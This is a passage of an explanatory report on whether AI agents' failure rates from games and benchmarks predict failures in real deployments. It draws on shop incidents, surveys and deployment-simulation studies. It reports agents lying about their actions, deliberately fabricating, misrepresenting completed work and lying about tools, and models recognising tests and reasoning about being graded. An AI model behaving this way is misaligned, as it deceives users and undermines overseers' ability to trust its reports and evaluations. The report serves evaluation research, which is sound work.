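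Pan and colleagues use "benchmark set" to mean a collection of tasks with known correct outputs. Teams without one compare versions of the agent on live work, ask users for feedback and monitor the running system. These methods can show that a new version is better than the old one, but they don't easily yield a failure rate. Some teams can't check results quickly. In one insurance business, mistakes show up only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

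The percentages in the table estimate how common each practice is, not how often agents fail. Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed estimates. They describe systems that reached at least the pilot stage, run by people who were willing to talk and were often in the researchers' own networks. The interviews and survey took place from April to November 2025, so companies may now allow longer runs.

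*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 94 tasks drawn from the work of seven companies, including choosing computer parts to meet a budget, screening job applicants and calculating dates for clinical trials. In the clinical trial tasks, moving one patient visit changes the permitted dates of later ones, so an agent that relies on an old date will get the next one wrong too.

Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 64.41 out of 100, the highest of 14 combinations of model and agent product. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, so the model alone is a poor guide to the result. The score gives partial credit and weights six types of work equally, however many tasks each has, so a score of 64 doesn't mean that the agent failed 36% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge wherever the grading needed one. It may have favoured its own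 work, but this wouldn't obviously explain the gap between the two products.

Scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. In a typical human resources task, the agent picks six of 24 applicants for an internship, and the grader compares its choice with the company's real interview decisions. If the company interviewed six people, picking at random would score 25% on average. But one criterion was "passion for cutting-edge technology", and another recruiter might have chosen a different six.

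*AlphaEval* takes its tasks from real companies, but it doesn't measure how often agents fail there. Its designers looked for long pieces of work, such as complete reports and applications, and kept the gaps and unstated rules in the original requests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 took an average of 46 turns per task, while most of the deployed agents in the survey stop for a person within ten steps. The two studies may not count steps the same way, but the difference is large enough to suggest that companies mostly give agents shorter stretches of work than the test does.

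Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product, and seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating it. Companies like these have no measured failure rate to publish.

### What monitoring can count

A company that records its agents' tool calls could measure some failures without a test. For the paper order, it could calculate the share of orders placed without a price query in the preceding hour, which would show how often agents skip the check in real work. To find out how often a skipped check did harm, the company would also need the supplier's price history.

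Andon Labs has published detailed examples of failures found through monitoring, but not the number of failures found or messages searched. People read almost every conversation with customers, while other models look for misbehaviour in short, overlapping stretches of the agents' messages. These models often can't tell whether an agent is telling the truth, because the evidence lies outside the stretch they see. A reasoning model later reads longer sections of the history.

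After noticing false claims, the organisers of the AI Village reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning. They found 64 cases, or about six per 10,000 summaries, in which an agent wrote that it would fabricate something and then did so. This count excludes agents that believe their own inventions, as o3 did with the contact list, because they express no intention to fabricate. The rate per task must also be higher, since one task can produce many summaries.

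Rates from automatic monitors need correcting too. If a share $r$ of actions are failures, and the monitor catches a share $s$ of them but also flags a share $f$ of the sound actions, the share of all actions that it flags is

$$\text{flagged} = s\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 orders have an unchecked price, and the monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 80 orders with a real failure and 198 that had none, which together make up 2.8% of all orders, almost three times the true rate. Tang and colleagues had this problem with the chatbot conversations they searched. To correct the estimate, a company has to check a sample of the flagged orders and a sample of the rest.

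### Incident reports from one shop

The press has covered agents' failures widely in 2026, and many of the stories are about one shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. It opened in April with an agent called Luna in charge. According to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026), Andon Labs gave Luna a reported $100,000 and a three-year lease, and let it choose products, set prices and hire staff.

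SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, the AI agent running the shop, got it ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work there. Bloomberg published *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) two weeks later. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident database, adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the store and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan because of system errors. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weaker evidence than a reporter's account.

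In the most informative case, the agent Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna dismissed the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. Writing the policy down was not enough, because nothing prompted Luna to read it when the employee was late.

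"17 of 23" is the employee's rate of lateness, not the agent's failure rate. To calculate the agent's failure rate, we would need to know on how many shifts the policy called for action, and on how many of those Luna took it.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how many failures occurred, because several articles and a database entry describe the same deployment, and some of the articles repeat another outlet's findings. A failure rate would also need a denominator, but nobody has counted the shops that agents run, or those shops' orders and shifts. Reporters are also more likely to write about an agent that buys too many candles than one that orders the right number. Fortune (2026) describes how an agent at an Andon Labs café advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. An incident database would leave out work like this because it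 records only failures.

### Why users see fewer failures

The failures that people notice in real use depend on both the agent and everything around it, most obviously human review. If an agent gets 5% of orders wrong and a reviewer stops nine in ten of those, only 0.5% of orders go through with errors. In the real vending business, people had to approve purchases, so nobody bought the $5 laptops. A reviewer also stopped an agent's email to MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer who had pretended to have $1 million to spend. Both would count as failures in a test of the agent alone but wouldn't appear in a record of harm.

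Reviewers are probably worse at catching the two failures that matter most here. A reviewer who sees an order for ten boxes at £18 has no reason to object unless they look up the price. If an agent never tries to confirm a delivery, the reviewer receives nothing to approve.

Short runs help because a person can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. Splitting a long job into twenty short ones reduces mistakes only if someone checks the work in between. A ten-step limit doesn't rule out either failure, since the paper order needs only eight tool calls.

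Fixed workflows may do more to prevent missed steps. One of the insurance agents that Pan and colleagues describe always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The agent can still do any of these badly, but the software ensures that the lookup happens. A firm could likewise build the price check and the delivery reminder into its ordering process, so the agent would no longer need to remember them.

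Companies also choose work in which mistakes do little harm. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, who can spot errors and are more forgiving than customers. Some agents can only read data and suggest actions, and others make changes in an isolated copy that must pass checks before the changes are applied. Five of the 20 teams reported that correctness fell as tasks became more complex, which gives them a reason to keep the hardest work for people. The survey does not cover agents that failed too often in development.

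Some failures go unnoticed. If an agent orders ten boxes of paper at the old price and the supplier charges the new one, the firm pays £50 more than it expected. The paper still arrives, so nobody will record a failure unless somebody compares the invoice with the order.

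## Do failure rates measured in games hold in real deployments?

Companies rarely publish failure rates for their agents, so a firm that wants an agent to order its paper may have only test results to go on. The firm could use those results to predict what kinds of failure will occur in its office, how models will rank, how often they will fail, or how well a remedy will work. Each of these predictions needs its own evidence.

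| What might carry over | What the firm would conclude | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | The agent may skip checks at work, as it does in the game | One well-documented case from real work |
| Ranking of models | The model that checks most in the game also checks most at work | Several models compared in both settings, with enough runs to tell them apart |
| Failure rate | The agent skips 40% of needed checks in the game, so it will skip 40% at work | Counts of needed and skipped checks in real work |
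| Effect of a remedy | Reminders halve skipped checks in the game, so they will halve them at work | A comparison of real work with and without reminders |

Evidence from real deployments best supports what games show about the kinds of failure to expect. The agents in Project Vend and similar shops, for example, told real customers things about their orders without checking them first. A firm can therefore use a game to learn what to watch for, but not to rule out many failures, because customers in the shops persuaded agents into mistakes that the games hadn't shown.

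A ranking could carry over even if the rates don't. If every model fails a tenth as often at work as in the game, the best model in the game is still the best choice. But rankings can change within a single game, as they did in the grid game when the map grew. They may also change with the opponent. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 12 video games. In the fighting game Street Fighter III, the small model Minitron-8B came fifth against the game's own fighters, but first when eight models fought each other. Each pair of models fought at most three rounds, so luck may have affected the result.

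Whether a remedy works can also depend on the model. Park and colleagues added steps in which the model reflects on its last move and plans the next one. These steps clearly improved GPT-4o's average rank across the games but helped a 3-billion-parameter Llama model very little.

### The case for and against games

In a game, researchers can record the full state and replay the same position with another model or an added reminder as often as their budget allows, which is seldom possible in real work. The full record helps them tell harmless skipped checks from harmful ones. If an agent loses track of a slow change over 300 turns of Civilization, the weakness probably isn't limited to the game, since the same model would be used to place a firm's orders.

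Some evidence suggests that games and office tasks have something in common. Park and colleagues trained two small Llama models on records of stronger models playing all 12 games, then tested the trained models on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0% to 8.4% on the easier tasks and from 0% to 12.6% on the harder ones. The 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 2.7% to 0.5% on the easier tasks and from 1.9% to 0% on the harder ones.

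Shopping isn't much like Street Fighter, so the larger model must have learned something fairly general, though it may have been quite basic. Park and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on unfamiliar game levels to the models producing valid actions more reliably, and a model that starts at 0% in a shop could easily improve from that alone. Because the experiment concerns what training on games teaches, it also doesn't show that a model that neglects its rivals in a game will neglect prices in a shop.

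The main argument against using games to estimate failure rates in deployment is that a failure rate depends on the situation as much as on the agent. An agent with a dozen units to move may skip a check that it would make if its only job were ordering paper. It may also skip checks in routine office work that it would make in a game, because office work offers fewer reminders that something needs checking. A game's failure rate is therefore not a safe upper limit for the rate in deployment.

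### From a rate in a game to a rate in use

What a firm needs to know is how many of its jobs will end in a failure that nobody catches. If each job contains at most one situation that could lead to a failure, that share is

$$R = \sum_s f_s \, p_s \, (1 - c_s)$$

Here $f_s$ is the share of jobs in which situation $s$ arises, $p_s$ is the chance that the agent fails in it, and $c_s$ is the chance that an alert, a rule or a person catches the failure in time.

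Suppose an agent skips 40% of the price checks it needs to make. At one firm, only 2% of orders need the check, and supplier alerts cover three quarters of those. The failure rate is 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 0.2% of orders. At another firm, 30% of orders need the check and there are no alerts, so the rate is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. The agent behaves the same way at both firms but fails 60 times as often at the second.

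Both patterns can occur within one firm. If 90% of its orders are like the first firm's and 10% like the second's, about 1.4% of all orders go wrong, and the smaller group accounts for 87% of the failures. The firm would do better to add a price check for that group than to look for a slightly more reliable model.

A game can help estimate only $p_s$, and only for situations that resemble those at work. The firm has to find $f_s$ and $c_s$ in its own records. In CivBench, a rival may be nearing victory during any long stretch of play, and no alert warns the agent. Both conditions raise the failure rate, whatever the agent's habits.

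### Failure rates on traps

Many tests of agents for business use have the same limitation as games, because their designers fill them with situations likely to cause a failure. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) tested healthcare and finance agents on 10,000 turns containing such traps. The agents failed on 41.79% of the turns. Bousetouane calls this a "trap conditional" rate and warns against reading it as an expected rate in production. In the formula, $f_s$ is close to 1 and $c_s$ is 0 for this test.

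The figure also averages over six very different setups. Bousetouane tested three Llama models, each with a poor context that had vague instructions and loosely described tools, and with a fuller one that had better instructions, reference material and guardrails.

| Model | Failures with the poor context | Failures with the fuller context | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.44% | 52.13% | 47% |
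| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.79% | 0.54% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.98% | 0.84% | 98% |

Leaving out the weakest model would lower the overall rate from 42% to 25% without changing how any agent behaves. A firm using one of the two stronger models with the fuller context would expect a rate below 1%, even on traps.

The table also shows why a remedy's effect in real deployments is hard to predict from a test. The fuller context cut all three models' failure rates by nearly the same amount, between 46 and 49 percentage points, but an agent that fails on 1% of real orders can't improve by that much. The relative reduction is also hard to apply, because it ranged from 47% to 99% within this one test.

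Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which makes the testing software, and a small language model did most of the scoring. Bousetouane also proposes a readiness score and reports that it almost perfectly separated the setups that failed a second test from those that passed. But there were only 12 setups, and the second test also consisted of traps, so the result provides no evidence about failures in a real hospital or bank.

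### How much depends on the task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) gives a better idea of how strongly a failure rate depends on the choice of tasks. It examines programs that predict whether an agent's run will fail. Researchers usually rate these programs by AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and published predictors often score between 0.85 and 0.94.

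Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspected that the predictors mostly recognise hard tasks. They illustrate this with two software repairs that the same agent attempted ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate scores 0.90 across the 20 runs without using any details of the individual runs, but it scores 0.5 among runs of the same task. In a collection of 80,036 coding runs, a similar predictor scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 among runs by the same model on the same task.

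The task can also affect the failure rate much more than the model does. In a collection covering 17 models and 134 tasks, a task's difficulty level and subject predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.568 for the model alone. Agents failed on 31% of runs at the easiest level, 71% at the middle level and 96% at the hardest. A test designer could therefore about triple the failure rate by choosing the hardest tasks instead of the easiest.

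The findings are more encouraging about using one model's results to predict another's. Across 500 coding tasks, the success rates of two models had a correlation of 0.863. A firm could record the jobs its current agent fails and expect the next agent to struggle with many of them.

Applying results to a different setting was less successful. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used results from one collection of coding runs to decide which tasks to attempt in another, the agent solved 46 tasks within its budget, compared with 52 when it started without that information. Both collections consisted of software repairs and were far more similar to each other than to a strategy game.

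The study also bears on $c_s$, because a firm might hope to catch failures by monitoring its agents as they work. Among runs of the same task, the monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested scored only about 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run. In their main simulation, stopping doubtful runs saved enough resources to be worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Failures were also harder to predict for stronger models. These monitors try to predict how a whole run will end, which is harder than detecting that an agent placed an order without querying the price.

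Most of the data come from coding. Customer-service tasks from a successor to τ-bench showed a similar split between task and run, but the findings about monitoring may not all hold for customer service.

### What changes outside the game

Rivals in Civilization VI are trying to win, so they will often exploit an agent that stops watching them. A company that supplies an office with paper has little reason to exploit a skipped check, although it may raise its prices anyway. An agent in an office therefore probably needs to check less often, which lowers $f_s$.

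The interface affects how likely the agent is to fail in a given situation. In Orak, GPT-4o earned 81.4% of the available score in the farming game Stardew Valley from a written description of the game, but nothing from screenshots alone. Many games also pause while the agent thinks. When Park and colleagues let the strategy game StarCraft II run in real time at its original difficulty, three models that had won 75% to 100% of their games won none. The models took 20 to 99 seconds per step. Such delays don't matter for paper prices, which change slowly, but they might for stock levels in a busy warehouse.

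Guidance and the harness may matter even more. CivBench only advises agents to check on their rivals, but a firm's ordering system can require a price check. If it does, $p_s$ for that check falls almost to zero, even for an agent that is careless in games. Bousetouane's results suggest that good instructions and well-described tools can also make a large difference, at least for models able to use them.

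Even a failure rate measured correctly in real use can be out of date after one model release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations before and after changes of model. False statements about tools became about three times as common when GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2, while false claims of background work became about half as common.

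The higher stakes of real work affect $c_s$, because firms tend to add approval steps where a mistake would be expensive, while nobody reviews an agent's moves in a game. It is less clear whether agents take more care when they believe the consequences are real, and none of the experiments described here varied only the stakes.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

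A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for thoughts about how somebody would oversee or grade its work. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of test runs, depending on the group of tests. The rates were highest in tests designed to tempt a model into cheating or scheming.

None of these tests was a strategy game. An agent playing Civilization VI knows that it is in a game, which might make it quicker to use nuclear weapons. It is less obvious why knowing this would make it check on its rivals less often.

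### When a test finds no failures

A test with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a failure never occurs in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$, where 3 approximates $-\ln 0.05$. After 23 games without a certain failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 12% or 13% per game. After 1,500 trials without it, the rate could be as high as 0.2%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same rule to 100,000 chatbot replies, for which the limit is 0.003%.

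The limit applies only to the kind of trial tested. If a firm samples 1,500 of its orders at random and finds none at an outdated price, such orders probably make up less than 0.2% of the total, but the agent may be skipping a larger share of the checks it needs to make. If only 2% of orders need a check, the sample contains about 30 that do, and the agent could still be skipping one needed check in ten. Finding 1,500 orders that need a check would take a sample of about 75,000. The best reason to use a trap test is that it can create these cases directly.

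The trials also need to be independent, and the grader has to detect failures. A thousand turns from five games are much closer to five trials than to a thousand, because one bad strategy can affect every turn of a game. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions raised the smallest rate they could rule out to about 0.003%, nearly seven times what $3/n$ would give.

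Even a large sample of conversations will usually miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of its method at about one in 200,000 messages.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues use that method, Deployment Simulation, to forecast failure rates from real conversations instead of specially written tests. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as false claims about tools or forbidden sexual content, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the new model's release, they apply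 the same grader to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

A random sample contains situations in roughly their real proportions, so nobody has to estimate each $f_s$ separately. The method doesn't measure $c_s$, because the grader judges only the reply, not whether the user noticed the problem.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They compared their forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had previously led a model to misbehave. The comparison is useful here because games, like Challenging Prompts, deliberately concentrate on difficult situations.

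For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, in which neither model failed, so the prompts predicted no direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation's predictions were correct in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the hard prompts' in 16 (59%). The simulation's lead across all 27 cases is smaller, but it is the better guide for developers because they can't know in advance which rates will change a lot.

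These comparisons cover only forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with violence, so they don't show how well hard prompts predict skipped checks. Still, the prompts predicted what happened next only modestly well, even though they came from the same product and the same kind of user, so a strategy game probably wouldn't do much better.

The forecast error varied a lot. OpenAI reports that the median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4.

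| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted a threefold rise. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

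Overall, the simulation predicted no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Its prediction was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Most rates had changed little, so the old rate was already a good prediction. Where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in eight of 11 categories.

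Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. They improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The simulation was more accurate than the hard-prompt forecasts in eight of nine categories, but in only six after the team corrected the hard-prompt forecasts. The team made this correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final comparison as confirmation.

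The researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find out where the errors came from. Any difference from its real rates had to come from the replay itself, not from a change in what users asked. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Unlike tests of agents, the table also includes a rate from real use for a failure close to an unowned commitment. GPT-5.4 claimed background work in about one reply in 12,000. Tang and colleagues estimated a rate about five times as high for empty commitments in older chatbot conversations, but the two teams used different definitions and graders. Both rates are per reply, not per opportunity, so a firm can't use them to predict how often an agent will break a promise to confirm a delivery.

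Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so the conversations also omit much of the work that matters to a firm.

### Replaying work with tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, but running an unreleased model on real systems to get those results could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex.

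The simulator's invented results were unconvincing when it had no extra help. When GPT-5.4 was shown one real and one simulated continuation of the same job and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Williams and colleagues then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the time of the job, a database of earlier tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. With these, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

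This is a promising result for realism, but a realistic answer can still be wrong. If a supplier's price has risen to £23, a simulated reply of £18 looks just as genuine. The original record is little help if the first agent never checked the price. A more careful agent that did check would get an invented answer, and might not be rewarded for its care. The copy of the code solves this problem for files, because the simulator can run many commands on it and return true results, but most offices have no such copy of their suppliers, stockrooms and colleagues.

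When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex jobs, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real rates. Forecasting a new model's rates is harder because the new model may act differently from the original record from the start.

The replay also covers only the agent's response to one message. In coding work, that response can involve many tool calls, so the replay could show that an agent never reads a file before changing it, but not whether the agent will keep a promise on a later day. OpenAI reports that simulating several exchanges didn't meaningfully improve its forecasts in early experiments, but its 20 categories describe individual replies, not follow-up work.

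### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat as a public substitute. It is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. They had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

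Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. This is surprisingly good for data that old. The WildChat rankings of models were also fairly accurate. Within each kind of misbehaviour, they had an average correlation of 0.57 with the rankings from real use.

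For the six categories of behaviour most relevant to agents, including promises of background work and false claims of completed work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. They also give an average error of only 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six. The two figures can't come from the same kind of average, so the 37 shouldn't be taken too literally. Larger errors for these six do make sense, though, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user.

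Sheahan and Carroll also found the most encouraging evidence that a ranking of models from artificial tests can match one from ordinary conversations. They used a judge model to look for any misaligned behaviour in the replies that 15 models from four companies gave to WildChat messages. Eleven of these models also had scores from Anthropic's Petri, a tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Both methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

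The agreement may be less impressive than it looks. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods could be measuring general quality, such as whether a model makes things up. A firm couldn't necessarily use a ranking by general quality to find the agent that is best at checking prices. The comparison is also between artificial conversations and real ones, and a game is a much more distant substitute for real use.

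### What a replay of long agent runs would need

To forecast how often an agent will fail at ordering paper, a company would need to replay a random sample of real orders, including the many routine ones in which nothing goes wrong. Some replays should begin in the middle of a long job, after the harness has shortened the agent's history.

The company would also need to record facts that the original agent never looked up. For each order, the record should include the supplier's price at every moment, the stock level, and any changes other people made. The replay has to apply those changes at the right times, whether or not the agent asks about them. Otherwise, the company can't use the replay to distinguish an agent that checks from one that happens to guess correctly.

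To test whether an agent keeps a commitment to do something on Tuesday, the replay should run the real harness, with its timers and stored records, and move the date forward to Tuesday to see whether the task gets done. If the agent hands the job to a clerk, a person or a model has to play the clerk. A model that accepts every task and never forgets would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

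For each order, the graders should record whether a check was necessary, whether the agent made it, and whether anyone caught a mistake. The company could then estimate $f_s$, $p_s$ and $c_s$ separately and see which a new alert or model changes. People would have to check a sample of the labels.

A useful forecast would take many runs. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, replaying 5,000 orders would produce about ten failures, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.4%. That is probably precise enough for deciding whether to use the agent, but not for choosing between two similar models. The company would then have to measure the same rate after deployment to know how far to trust the next forecast.

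Only companies that already run agents have the records for such a replay, and the records contain private information. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of long, tool-using work over several sessions, which companies could check against their private data. Researchers could then run the same ten or so models through a game and through replayed office work, to see whether the models that neglect their rivals in the game also order at last week's price in the office work.
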